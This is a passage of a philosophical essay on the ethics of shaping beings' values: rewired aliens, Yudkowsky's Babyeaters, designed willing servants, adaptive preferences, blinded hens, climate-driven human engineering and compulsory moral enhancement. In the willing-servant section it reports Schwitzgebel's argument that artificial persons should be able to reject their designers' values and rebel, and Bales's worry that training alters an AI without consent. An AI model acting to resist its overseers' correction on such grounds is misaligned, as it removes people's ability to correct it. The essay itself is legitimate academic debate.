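Pruss (2026) makes a similar argument about digital people. He argues that we make artifacts for our own purposes, and that we have no right to impose a purpose on a person's life, even if our purpose is for her to live freely. But couples often have a child in the hope that she will live freely, and nobody thinks they wrong her. Pruss also objects that designers control a digital person's basic purposes, which ordinary parents don't. This objection seems closer to the real worry, although it isn't obvious that leaving those purposes to chance would respect the digital person more.

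Habermas's contrast with upbringing is weaker than it looks. Nobody can argue their way out of having a particular mother tongue, or out of having a gene, whether it came from natural selection or an engineer. Petersen imagines that, hundreds of millions of years from now, natural selection has made people indifferent to tobacco and much keener on art and science. They would hardly be less free than we are. If a machine then built a molecular duplicate of one of them, it would be strange to think the duplicate was less free than the original.

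This is a good reply to the worry about authorship, but it doesn't answer the worry about equality, because the evolved person has no designer to be unequal to. Whether the aliens can be the engineer's equals probably depends on what he does after designing them. If he goes home, they can tell him he chose badly, take him to court and ignore his advice. If he stays as their employer and keeps a machine that could adjust their wants again, they have good reason to feel inferior.

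The answer may also depend on why the engineer chose those values. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him. He suspects that designers can preserve a creature's autonomy if they choose its goals for the sake of its flourishing and leave it plenty of freedom to decide how to flourish. The dim-planet children could pass this test, since the engineer wants them to live well and they can do what they like in the dark.

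### Half a change for the Babyeaters

In *Three Worlds Collide*, the pilot's plan to limit Babyeaters to one child at a time would also take effect before birth. The Xenopsychologist objected that the children would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies.

A child born under the plan would find it hard to argue that the plan made it worse off. Changing how many children Babyeaters have would probably also change which children they have, so without the plan this child would probably never have existed. If it had, its parent would almost certainly have eaten it. The child therefore has a complaint only if its life is worse than no life. The Xenopsychologist evidently thinks it would be, since she considers killing kinder. Her conclusion seems too quick, because people can have lives worth living while failing at ideals they care about deeply.

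But the plan is still bad if somebody could also remove the want. The complete change would produce children without the self-loathing, and it wouldn't override anything those children already wanted. Choosing the partial change would be like choosing the life of 40 over the life of 160.

Even a complete genetic change might not be enough, because Babyeaters also teach their ideal and the genes affect only the hardwired part. A child who grew up hearing that "good" means "to eat children" might be as ashamed of not wanting to eat them as the pilot's offspring would be of having none to eat. Removing the desire might also damage the child's sense of honour and loyalty, which have the same evolutionary origin. The adults would still see their descendants as corrupt, because the adults are committed to the practice and don't merely have a taste for it.

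The crew's later plan, to alter the brains of living children, falls between creating a being and altering one. These children do have wants, but what they want most is to avoid being eaten. The change would stop them from growing up to eat their own young, who would then be spared what these children are begging to escape.

### The animal that wants to be eaten

Philosophers have taken these arguments furthest in discussing *willing servants*, beings designed from the start to want to serve. A comic example comes from Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), in which a large cow-like animal offers diners parts of its own body to eat. Arthur is horrified and refuses. His companion Zaphod thinks it is better to eat an animal that wants to be eaten than one that doesn't. He orders steaks, and the animal goes off to shoot itself.

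Zaphod has a point, since an ordinary cow wants to go on living, whereas this animal gets exactly what it wants. Even so, most readers side with Arthur. Petersen thinks that making such an animal would probably be wrong, but he defends designing people who want to do something less drastic, such as laundry. He began this defence in 2007. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) reports that the few philosophers who had written about intelligent robot servants by then mostly regarded them as a new form of slavery.

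*Designing People to Serve* imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make a person out of flesh or metal and give her almost any hardwired wants. Petersen considers its buttons in order:

1. One makes an ordinary baby from two people's DNA. This seems no worse than fertility treatments that people already use.
2. Another makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics. Parents already try to raise children like that.
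3. Another makes someone who enjoys nothing more than making other people happy.
4. The last makes someone who longs to wash and fold laundry, or to look after your children in particular.

At each step, Petersen challenges the reader to say what makes this button worse than the one before. Evolution might have produced the mathematician or the benefactor, and nobody would have thought it wrong to give birth to one. He suspects people are uneasy partly because they confuse pressing the button with brainwashing someone who already wanted something else. He also points to Labradors, which people bred to love fetching. The dog still wants to fetch for its own sake, and fetching is good for it.

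Petersen admits he can't always shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy". But he gives such feelings little weight, because people have so often felt the same about anyone different from them.

### If the alternative is not existing

Petersen also relies on the non-identity problem. A launderer made by the machine isn't worse off for not being a sculptor, since the sculptor button would have made a different person. Perhaps we should press the sculptor button if we can press only one. But if we can press both, the launderer is one more worthwhile life. Anyone who thinks it wrong to add lives that are good but not the best possible would also have to object to most human births.

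Bales agrees that without the desire to serve, a system's psychology would be so different that it would presumably be a different system. He and Petersen may both be conceding too much. An alien embryo seems to become the same alien whichever star it is edited to love, and most theories of identity allow a person to survive a drastic change in her values. If values don't settle who someone is later in life, they may not settle it at the start either. In that case, the same being might have been a launderer or a sculptor, and the launderer could complain about what was done to it, as anyone else could.

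Even if the launderer couldn't have been anyone else, Bales holds that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. For example, it can be wrong for a husband to switch his wife's restaurant order to a healthier dish while she is away from the table, even if she does no worse with it. Bales also uses Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who conceive a child to sell it into slavery. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, adds parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it nine happy years, then kill it painlessly and spend the money they save on other things.

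These are horrifying cases, and they show that people can't excuse everything they do to a child by pointing out that it would otherwise not exist. But in each case somebody acts against a person who already exists. The wife had ordered something else, and the nine-year-old presumably wants to live. A willing servant, by contrast, spends its days doing what it likes. To apply the lesson to servants, Bales needs a further idea, which he takes from Doran Smolkin. On this view, creating someone wrongs her if her life will lack one of the central goods people need to flourish, and autonomy is one of those goods. So the dispute is again about whether a willing servant lacks anything important.

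All of this assumes that no one exists until the designer has finished, which may be false of artificial minds. Developers shape a machine-learning system's goals gradually, adjusting the system until it behaves as they want. Bales remarks in a note that such a system might undergo brainwashing if its desires changed during training, but he leaves the problem for another occasion. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, treats design as pure creation, because there are no values or capacities to override before the programming. Petersen considers a robot body that could receive either of two programs. If the robot *is* the body, giving it the launderer's program could harm it, but so could dismantling it before it was programmed, which he finds absurd. That is a fair point about an unprogrammed body, but a half-trained system has already been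 partly programmed. If a being with wants of its own appears partway through training, every later adjustment alters it without its consent. If it appears only at the end, training creates it. Nobody can reliably tell when, or whether, such a being appears.

### What the servant might lack

Mark Walker made the objection from autonomy in 2006 using the example of a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, which is satisfied only when it is looking after your two children. As soon as somebody switches it on, it hurries to your house and begs to look after them. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Walker calls it a "happy slave" and says that its makers have robbed it of the ability to choose and carry out its own life plan.

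Petersen replies that someone with a strong hardwired desire to look after children is as free as someone with an equally strong desire to sculpt. Either can reflect on the desire and decide not to act on it, as Gandhi did with hunger when he fasted. If a nanny hardwired this way decided to leave, he thinks it would be wrong to stop it. He also thinks that if people stopped wearing clothes, we would owe it to launderers hardwired to want to do laundry to dirty some clothes for them to wash.

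The comparison with Gandhi doesn't help Petersen much, since people admire fasting because it is so hard. A nanny that can leave only as easily as most people can stop eating isn't very free to leave. Humans also want many things besides food, so hunger alone doesn't decide what they do with their lives. Bales objects on these grounds to servants that want nothing unrelated to their service. He draws on Mele, who thinks a designer compels a being by giving it desires it has no practical ability to shed. A servant with no other desires has nothing that could move it to change. Its designer could avoid this objection by giving it a wider range of wants, and Bales accepts that a being that serves humans only to some extent might be autonomous.

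Bales's main objection is that a servant's wants are *derivative*. It wants to vacuum, for example, because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares the servant to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and never puts her own wishes first. She seems to lack self-respect, and even she has more wishes of her own than the servant does. The objection is convincing for servants whose wants all depend on someone else's. It doesn't apply to Petersen's launderer, which would love clean sheets even on a planet without people, or to Labradors, which, as Bales points out, often want to fetch long after their owners have had enough.

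Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza also appeal to self-respect, arguing that artificial beings with the moral standing of humans should have an appropriate sense of their own worth. Adams's animal lacks this, since it thinks its life is worth less than a few people's dinner. Schwitzgebel argues that self-respect is valuable in itself by asking readers to imagine that such a being comes to recognise its own worth while as little else as possible changes. He thinks this change makes the world better, but admits that the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition.

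Serving others doesn't have to show a lack of self-respect. Schwitzgebel describes a custodian named Cam who has tidied the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job, likes to stop professors for short intellectual conversations, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. He would leave if conditions became bad enough. A soldier who dies to save a child may also respect himself, but dying to save only the child's left hand would be a mistake.

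There would be nothing wrong with a robot that chose a life like Cam's. But Schwitzgebel argues that it would be neither safe nor aligned. He counts a system as safe only if people can rely on it never to act against human interests, and as aligned only if its goals match human goals. He concludes that nobody should make a person who is safe and aligned, unless it were the only way to save humanity, because any person should be able to reject her designers' values and rebel if they oppress her. This conclusion depends on his strict definitions. A robot that gladly helped people and resisted only serious abuse would count as unsafe, though many people would be happy to live with it.

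Schwitzgebel and Garza also propose giving artificial people something like a long childhood, in which they can explore their values and perhaps reject the ones their makers preferred. This would answer part of Walker's objection. Dim-planet children already have such a childhood. They love the dark because of how they are built, but they can still come to admire the gardens, just as people come to admire things their parents never cared about.

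### What the designer might be doing wrong

Suppose the engineer makes the next generation love the dark because he owns a mine and needs workers who will be happy in it. The children want exactly what they would have wanted if he had designed them for their own sake. They score +4 a year, respect themselves and may leave whenever they like. If he has still done something wrong, it must be because of something about him, not their condition.

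Chomanski thinks that he has. In his view, people who design servants display *manipulativeness*, which is a vice in Aristotle's sense of a bad character trait. The manipulative person is too ready to arrange other people's choices to suit himself. This objection doesn't require the servant to be harmed or unfree, so Petersen can't answer it with an evolved duplicate. A species that evolved to love laundry has no designer, so nobody has been manipulative. But if the evolved species lacked self-respect, Schwitzgebel could pity it as much as he pities a designed one.

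Petersen's best reply draws on Kant, who held that we must never treat a person *merely* as a means. A shopkeeper and her customer use each other without disrespect, because each also lets the other pursue her own ends. The miners are pursuing their own ends too, but the mine owner respects those ends only after making sure they suit him. A shopkeeper who made her customers want whatever she had overstocked wouldn't be respecting them by selling it to them.

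Bales thinks that someone is less autonomous if she has her desires because they serve her creator's interests, whatever those desires are. This implies that the miners are less autonomous than identical aliens whom the engineer made out of kindness. Bales can accept this because he thinks autonomy depends partly on people's relationships to one another. It seems simpler to say that the miners are as autonomous as anyone else but that the mine owner disrespected them, and Bales already agrees about the disrespect.

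An objection to the designer's attitude doesn't apply to a designer who makes a launderer because she sincerely thinks that launderers have joyful lives. Nor does it give anyone a reason to feel sorry for the launderer. It also doesn't settle how serious the wrong is, and Chomanski doubts that the wrong should usually be a crime.

Chomanski supports this with the example of a philosophy professor who wants a talented student to carry on his work. In one version, he gives her slanted careers advice. In another, he slips a mind-control pill into her water. In a third, he meets her when she has just arrived with no idea what she wants to do, and he gradually instils in her the values that will lead her to philosophy. All three are wrong, but Chomanski thinks only the pill might justify a violent response, because only the pill overrides capacities and values the student already has. A designer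 of servants is more like the professor in the third version, because he gives values to a being that has none yet and has to get them from somewhere.

The comparison makes the designer's conduct seem more acceptable than it is. The student can discover in her second year that she prefers chemistry, but Chomanski's servants can overcome their desire to serve only with great effort. Chomanski concedes that the law might have to prohibit making extremely servile beings, and Adams's animal would presumably be one of them.

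## Is it wrong to fit a being to a bad environment?

In the original dim-planet case, the star dimmed by itself and nobody could reverse the dimming, so the engineer had to either change the aliens or leave them to suffer. But many bad environments are ones that somebody made or could improve, and then it is fair to ask why the beings who live there should be the ones to change.

Compare three planets:

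- On the *unlucky* planet, the star dimmed naturally and nobody can restore it.
- On the *repairable* planet, the star also dimmed naturally, but mirrors in orbit could bring the light back at a cost.
- On the *plundered* planet, engineers dimmed the star themselves by drawing off its energy to sell, and nobody can restore it.

An engineer rewires the aliens on all three planets. On each planet, they live for forty years at +4 and their gardens fall into ruin, so their lives are equally good. But people who would accept the rewiring on the unlucky planet might well hesitate to accept it on the repairable one and be outraged by it on the plundered one.

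### What the sunlight is worth

On the repairable planet, the engineer rewires the aliens even though mirrors could restore their sunlight. Suppose the mirrors would lower each alien's welfare somewhat, through extra work and higher taxes. Before we subtract that loss, forty years of restored sunlight come to +160. How much welfare the aliens should be willing to give up for the mirrors depends on how we count the wants that the rewiring takes away.

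| How we count | Rewired life | Mirrors beat rewiring if they cost each alien less than |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, only wants held that year | +160 | 0 |
| Preference-affecting view, both old wants are tastes | 0 | 160 |
| Preference-affecting view, gardens are a commitment and fall to ruin | -200 | 360 |

On the total view, satisfying a new want is as good as satisfying an old one, so rewiring wins even if the mirrors would cost each alien a single point. On the preference-affecting view, the aliens should pay far more to keep their sky, especially if they are committed to the gardens. (Above 280 points, though, they would do better to leave both the sky and their minds alone and live at -120.)

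These figures compare the mirrors with the full rewiring. If the engineer removed only the craving for sunlight, each alien would still get 2 points a year from the gardens, or 80 in all, and the mirrors would add at most another 80. Someone who thinks we should always repair the environment first would have to explain why each alien should give up 100 points to keep a craving it wouldn't miss. The case for repair is much stronger when the alternative is losing a commitment.

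It also matters who bears the loss. If the engineer could afford the mirrors but rewires the aliens because that is cheaper, he saves his own money by making them give up the gardens.

### When the engineers dimmed the star

The engineers don't earn more credit for rewiring the aliens by first making their environment worse. On the plundered planet, rewiring raises each alien's total by 280, just as it does on the unlucky planet. But if a sunny year used to score +4, the engineers took 280 points from each alien before giving 280 back. If they had dimmed the star further, so that each year scored -10, the total without rewiring would have been -400, and they could have claimed a benefit of 560.

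The engineers' guilt is no reason to refuse the aliens the rewiring, since refusing would only punish the victims. If a stranger with no share in the profits offers them the same operation, he does nothing worse than he would on the unlucky planet. The engineers' main wrong was dimming the star. If they then treat the rewiring as full compensation, they commit another wrong, because they still owe the aliens for the gardens and for the choice they took away.

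The rewiring also makes that debt easy to escape, because contented aliens are unlikely to seek compensation. Engineers who can make their victims stop minding the harm also have less reason to leave other stars alone.

### The fox and the grapes

Some philosophers look for the fault in the wants that people form in bad environments. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares them too green. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a 1983 book reissued in 2016, to raise a problem for utilitarians. If only satisfied wants count, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks them sour anyway. But he thinks them sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster called such preferences *adaptive preferences*.

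On the repairable planet, the aliens will say they want mirrors if someone asks before the rewiring. Afterwards they will say no, because bright light now bothers them. An engineer who doesn't want to pay for mirrors can therefore rewire everyone first and then ask. We can't use preferences to choose between options if those preferences will adapt to whichever option we choose.

Elster didn't object to a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have, which Elster called *character planning*. Such a person wants to change his wants and works towards it, whereas the fox's want changes through a mechanism he neither chooses nor notices. Elster therefore objected to how the fox's preference arose. If the fox had tasted the grapes and disliked them, he would have the same preference, and there would be nothing wrong with it.

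An alien that asks for the rewiring is planning its own character, using surgery instead of meditation. A secretly rewired alien is harder to classify, because somebody planned the change but the alien's wants changed without its knowledge, like the fox's. In the book's *Preface and acknowledgements*, Elster admits that he had been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character. He now saw limits to such planning, and some hubris in believing that people can master their own souls. Better machines might remove those limits, but they would make the hubris more dangerous.

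### Content with too little

The *contented slave* is a slave who doesn't want to be free. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin noticed that if freedom meant being able to do whatever one wants, a master could free his slaves by getting them to want nothing but slavery. He concluded that freedom depends on what options someone has, whether or not she wants to take them. EBSCO's *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* describes his warning about societies that solve the problems of liberty by eliminating the desire for it. He saw this in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, whose governments dismissed "bourgeois liberty" as hollow.

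On Berlin's account, the mirrors would give the aliens a new option, but rewiring them would not. He also thought that a person who can't get something is unfree only if other people's arrangements prevent her from getting it. So the aliens on the unlucky planet are merely unfortunate, while those on the plundered planet are also unfree, and would still be unfree after being rewired.

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with how we measure how well a life is going. He argued that people who are poor for long enough often stop complaining and take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. For example, he cites a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a terrible famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. The widows were very unlikely to be that much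 healthier. These answers express beliefs about health more than wants, but low expectations can shape both.

*Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum 2001) discusses women in India who had accepted violent husbands, or lower pay than men, as part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that every society should secure a list of capabilities, such as health and bodily safety, for all people, even those who have learned to do without them. She and Sen fault such preferences mainly for their content, because people who have them go without things that matter. Nussbaum doesn't object when someone gives up a childhood wish to fly, although that person has also adapted a want to what is possible.

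Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that we can't identify adaptive preferences by looking for a lack of autonomy, and that we need a theory of what is good for people. For instance, a hungry woman who gives most of her food to her sons may have thought hard about it and found no better way to secure their support in old age. Her choice may be autonomous, yet it leaves her malnourished. In later work, Khader also considers where a preference came from. Roughly, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in bad conditions, and she would probably give it up in better ones.

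People who judge values by their content can condemn the slave's contentment even if he was born with it, because he still lacks his freedom. They have less reason to object to a love of dimness, because the dark doesn't harm a rewired alien, and they must judge that love the same way on all three planets. Elster must also judge it the same way on the unlucky planet and the plundered one, because the same operation produces it on both. Those two planets differ in what the engineers did to the star, which nobody could discover by studying the aliens' minds.

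### Whose contentment should we doubt?

Calling a preference adaptive is an easy way to dismiss people whose lives we wouldn't want. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes holds that physical disabilities don't by themselves make people worse off overall, and that any overall harm comes from injustice. Many disabled people say they are happy as they are. A sceptic can answer that they have merely adapted, but Barnes warns that this answer would let us explain away anyone's satisfaction with an unusual life. It works only if we already have another reason to think the life is bad. In her reply to the philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, Barnes (2016) adds that they overlooked special problems about knowledge that arise when discussing a marginalised group.

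Doubts about disabled people's testimony can affect their medical care. *If Not Now Then When* discusses Hickson, a disabled Black man. A hospital judged that invasive treatment would be pointless and cruel for him. The hospital said it acted on his dire prognosis, while others pointed to a recording of a doctor's comments about his quality of life. Outsiders, including doctors, are known to rate disabled people's lives lower than disabled people do themselves.

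Believing every report of contentment would be a mistake too. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) points out that people routinely adapt to mistreatment and claim to be satisfied. But disabled people who are happy with their lives still complain about stairs and rude officials, so their satisfaction isn't automatic, unlike a rewired alien's approval. We can therefore take Barnes's warning seriously and still give little weight to the alien's thanks.

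The environment is also often easier to change than the being. A ramp beside the stairs, for example, helps someone who uses a wheelchair without requiring her to want anything different.

### Hens and cages

Farming provides the closest real case. A hen about to lay looks for a nest, and a bare wire cage doesn't have one. The farmer could add a nest, or a breeder might one day produce a hen that doesn't want one.

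The American philosopher Bernard Rollin considered such changes in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* (1995). His *principle of conservation of welfare* allows people to alter animals genetically only if the altered animals are no worse off than the stock they came from. Rollin thought it would be better to change the farms. But he thought an animal that fits a poor environment is better off than one that doesn't, so he didn't consider removing the urge to nest wrong in itself.

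Rollin's principle has a loophole. Suppose a hen in a yard scores +4 a year, an ordinary hen in a cage scores -3, and an altered hen in a cage scores 0. A farmer who moves his hens from the yard to the cage has altered no genes, so the principle doesn't apply. The principle then permits him to replace them with altered hens, because the altered hens are 3 points better off than the caged hens they came from. Together, the two steps take the hens on the farm from +4 to 0. To close the loophole, Rollin would have to compare the altered hens with hens in decent conditions, but then the principle would forbid an alteration that relieves suffering.

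The best-known experiment concerned hens' sight, not their urge to nest or any other want. Ali and Cheng (1985) compared genetically blind hens with sighted hens of the same stock. The blind hens laid more eggs and had better plumage, probably because crowded hens peck one another's feathers less when they can't see. Better plumage is some evidence of better welfare, but egg counts are weak evidence, since a miserable hen can still lay well. Blindness may also cause problems of its own. Collins and colleagues (2011) observed blind chickens walking in circles and pecking at the air.

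Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, called this puzzle the *blind chicken problem*. He found that attempts to justify the common feeling against breeding such hens were full of logical fallacies and question-begging. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* mentions, alongside the hens, cows that can't feel anything, which raise the same puzzle. Such a cow would score 0, better than a suffering one, and would have no wants to frustrate.

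Thompson suspected that the feeling reflects beliefs about virtue. According to Racine, the vices Thompson saw in the project include arrogance, coldness and "calculating venality." That description fits a farmer who breeds blind hens to pack more of them into a shed, but not a vet who alters hens to relieve their suffering and earns nothing from it. Similarly, the helpful stranger doesn't share the guilt of the engineers on the plundered planet.

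Defenders of breeding blind hens face the non-identity problem. Breeding for blindness changes which chicks hatch, so the breeder can't claim to have benefited any particular hen, although he can say that the shed contains less suffering.

Farmers built the hens' cages for profit and could replace them. The European Union has banned barren cages since 2012. Farmers who still use cages must give each hen a nest, a perch, litter and at least 750 square centimetres of space, up from 550. That is only a little more than a sheet of A4 paper, but it shows that people can improve the cage without altering the hen.

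Someone who wants to help caged hens next year might still favour altering them, because reform is slow. But altering them might make reform slower. Suppose the visible misery of unaltered hens would lead farmers to replace cages with yards after ten years. At -3 points a year in a cage and 4 in a yard, the hens that successively fill one place on the farm would total 10 × -3 + 20 × 4 = 50 points over thirty years. If the hens were altered to score 0 a year, and this stopped people from objecting to cages for all thirty years, the total would be 0. In this example, alteration does better only if reform would otherwise take more than about seventeen years.

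### Changing people to suit the climate

In *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) suggest that people might alter themselves to limit climate change. They cite estimates that livestock cause 18 per cent, or even 51 per cent, of greenhouse gas emissions, and note that many people who would like to give up red meat lack the willpower. A skin patch, similar to a nicotine patch, might prime the immune system to react to proteins in beef, making it unpleasant to eat.

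At first, the patch's wearer would still want the steak but wouldn't enjoy it. In time, she might learn to dislike it. The idea of using drugs such as the hormone oxytocin to make people more altruistic is closer to engineering a change in values. Another idea, making people smaller, would alter only their bodies. If Americans were 15 centimetres shorter on average, men would weigh 23 per cent less and women 25 per cent less, and they would need less food.

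Liao, Sandberg and Roache argue only that such measures deserve consideration, not that anyone should adopt them. They also insist that the measures be voluntary, perhaps with incentives such as tax breaks. Someone who wears the patch to help her keep a resolution is planning her own character, in Elster's sense. Unlike the aliens, many of the people who would change have helped to make the environment bad. The equivalent on the plundered planet would be for the engineers to rewire themselves to stop wanting the star's energy.

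Incentives make the proposal less attractive. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the most disadvantaged people might be unable to refuse money for being smaller, and would then bear most of the burden. They answer that a theory of justice could address this, for example by withholding the incentive from anyone likely to end up disablingly short. That would keep people from becoming too short, but it wouldn't stop the poor from making most of the sacrifice.

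Zwarthoed objects in *On the limited appeal of human engineering* that every method of reducing height, from advanced technology to undernutrition, has highly undesirable consequences. She adds that Liao and colleagues offer no ethical framework for weighing these consequences against the damage from climate change.

*Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* argues that human engineering would be hard to make voluntary, just and effective at once. Suppose 100 people share a climate that stays safe if at least 90 of them accept an alteration. Each person who accepts loses 1 point, and everyone gains 5 points if the climate stays safe. If 90 people accept, they gain 4 points each while the ten who refused gain 5, which is unfair. If only 80 accept, each of them loses a point and the climate becomes unsafe anyway. Compulsion would avoid both results, but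 Liao and colleagues reject it.

The same reply claims that each person does better by refusing, whatever the others do. That isn't quite true, because if exactly 89 others have accepted, the next person gains 4 points by joining them, but hardly anyone in a population of billions will be in that position. The reply also says reversible alterations are better, which counts in favour of drugs and against making children smaller.

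The dilemma arises only if the alteration is a sacrifice. In *Human Enhancement and the Proper Response to Climate Change*, Fanciullo argues that some enhancements could reduce the harm from climate change and also benefit the people who adopt them. The meat patch might benefit someone who already wants to eat less beef, but someone who is happy eating steak doesn't have that reason to wear one.

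In 2025, Parker Crutchfield and Blake Hereth proposed sparing farm animals by deliberately promoting alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat that people get from tick bites. Their proposal doesn't depend on people volunteering. Koeder (2026), in *Published today*, thinks they meant it less as a realistic plan than as a theoretical scenario to draw attention to the cruelty of the meat industry.

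In *Why making people allergic to meat isn't the solution*, he and Ebert nevertheless consider the proposal morally problematic. They argue that infecting people would violate their right against bodily interference. The proposal would probably also backfire, because most people who avoid red meat eat more poultry and fish, and it takes a hundred or more chickens to replace the meat from one cow. The allergy would also leave people wanting meat they could no longer safely eat, much as the pilot's plan in *Three Worlds Collide* would have left the Babyeaters longing to eat children they didn't have.

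## May values be changed by force when they harm others?

In the earlier variants of the dim-planet case, only the aliens suffered for loving their gardens. In the last variant, the gardens take water that a neighbouring species needs to live. The aliens can still object that their values were changed without their consent, but they also took the water without the neighbours' consent.

The neighbours clearly have a claim to the water. But the harm comes from the pumps, and an engineer can shut those down without altering anyone's brain. He has a reason to alter the aliens' brains only if he can't keep the pumps off, perhaps because the aliens dig new wells every night.

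Shutting the pumps is hard on the aliens, who each lose 5 points a year from missing the sunlight. If the ruined gardens take another 5 points a year from each of them, each alien's total over forty years is -400. Removing the craving for light would raise that to -200, but it wouldn't help the neighbours. Removing the devotion to the gardens would make the neighbours safer, but on a preference-affecting view it would do nothing for the aliens, because an abandoned commitment still counts. On that view, the engineer can defend removing the devotion only by appeal to the neighbours' safety, not as a kindness to the aliens.

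### Defending the Babyeater children

The Babyeaters of *Three Worlds Collide* have far more victims. The argument for changing them by force is that people may use force to defend a child from someone about to kill it, even a parent who believes he is doing right.

Philosophers usually set three conditions on defensive force. The target must be liable, meaning he has lost his usual right not to be harmed. The force must be necessary, meaning nothing milder would work about as well. It must also be proportionate to the harm it prevents.

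The adults seem to be liable, because they know that the children run away and beg, and they could have altered themselves to have one child each. They sincerely think the killing is noble, but Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that someone responsible for an unjust threat can be liable even if he isn't to blame for it. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson goes further and allows people to kill an attacker who isn't responsible at all because a drug has driven him temporarily mad.

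Proportionality is also easy to satisfy. The ship's pilot says the Babyeaters kill about ten times as many children every year as there are adults. Since each child takes about a month to die, there are roughly five dying children for every six adults at any moment. A war that killed every adult would take about as many lives as the adults take in five weeks.

It is much harder to show that changing their values is necessary. Rescuers could take the children away and guard them, but one officer asks what would happen when those children grew up and wanted to eat their own children. Unless somebody changed what they wanted, the guards could never leave. The Confessor won't let the pilot declare a crusade until he has faced this problem, and asks him whether he means to keep the surviving Babyeaters under human rule for ever.

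The Superhappies' milder method is to delay the infants' consciousness until after the hunt. If it works, the adults can go on wanting to hunt, and their values need to change only where they insist on a conscious victim. But making the Babyeaters give up pain as well would not protect any child from being eaten, so that demand needs some other justification.

The crew's plan to kill most of the adults if prison proves too expensive is morally doubtful for a similar reason. Rescuers don't have to ruin themselves to spare an attacker, but they may not kill him just to save money.

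### Prison, sterilisation or a new mind

Suppose nobody can delay the point at which the infants become conscious. The rescuers could then lock up the adults for life, sterilise them or rewire them so they no longer want to eat children.

| Method | What the adult keeps | What it loses | Can the rescuers undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison for life | Its values | Its freedom and the chance to eat children | They can release it, but can't return the years |
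| Sterilisation | Its values and much of its freedom | Any future children, and so the chance to sacrifice them | Perhaps |
| Rewiring | Its freedom and its children | Its idea of goodness | Only if they can restore the old values |

Sterilisation doesn't protect the children who are already alive, so the rescuers would still have to guard them. It prevents future victims from existing, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't defend anyone in particular.

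By human standards, rewiring probably treats the adults best, because it leaves them free and content. The adults would judge it differently, and in their language the word for "wrong" has the same symbol as "mercy". All three methods stop them from making the sacrifice they believe in, but rewiring would also make them reject it. An adult Babyeater might therefore prefer prison to rewiring, because a prisoner can stay loyal to its beliefs, and perhaps it would prefer death too.

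The rescuers could let each adult choose between prison and rewiring. If they are justified in imprisoning it anyway, offering rewiring takes nothing away from it. But they mustn't make the prison harsher to encourage the adult to accept rewiring.

Offering treatment as an alternative to prison also doesn't justify the treatment if the prison sentence is unjust. In 1952, a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of homosexual acts, and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. Turing had harmed nobody, so the court had no right to impose either prison or treatment.

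### Drugs for offenders

Courts still use such drugs. A Californian law of 1996, for example, provides for drugs that suppress testosterone as a condition of parole for some people who have committed sexual offences against children. Ethicists have mostly assumed that an offender must consent to such treatment. Thomas Douglas challenged the assumption in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* (2014). His argument runs roughly as follows:

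1. The state may sometimes imprison an offender without his consent to stop him from offending again.
2. Prison overrides important rights, such as the rights to move freely and to choose one's company. The offender's crime has made him liable to lose them.
3. If a crime can make someone liable to lose those rights, it might also make him liable to lose some of his right over his own body, especially if a drug would harm him less than years in a cell.
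4. So anyone who accepts compulsory prison and rejects compulsory drugs has to explain why the right over one's body is so much harder to lose.

Jared Craig replied in *Incarceration, Direct Brain Intervention, and the Right to Mental Integrity* (2016) that forced brain interventions violate a right to mental integrity that prison does not violate. Douglas's defenders can answer that prison changes minds too. Years of boredom and fear may leave a man timid or violent, and they don't change him by giving him reasons.

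But prison doesn't let the state choose what a prisoner will value. Nelson Mandela came out after 27 years still opposed to apartheid. If the South African government could have removed that opposition with a drug, it could have released him within a week and had one less critic. Governments sometimes punish the wrong people, and a prisoner who keeps his beliefs can still say so. This is a strong reason to prefer prison when the state wants to change someone's beliefs, and a weaker one when it wants to reduce an urge.

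The distinction matters because an offender's attraction to children is a taste, which he may hate and be glad to lose. A Babyeater is committed to eating its children and proud of it, so Douglas's argument is weakest in its case. But the rescuers could never safely release an adult with that commitment.

### Making everybody more moral

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 article that if scientists ever develop safe treatments that make people more moral, there are strong reasons to make them compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water. They reasoned that the people who most need such treatments are the least likely to volunteer. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they added that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, whereas modern weapons may soon let a few people destroy civilisation.

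John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people need the freedom to do wrong. He called this the "freedom to fall", adapting a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Harris thinks there is no virtue in choosing well if a person can't choose badly. He would rather improve people's reasoning and education. Persson and Savulescu answer that naturally kind people, who could never bring themselves to commit murder, are no less free than murderers.

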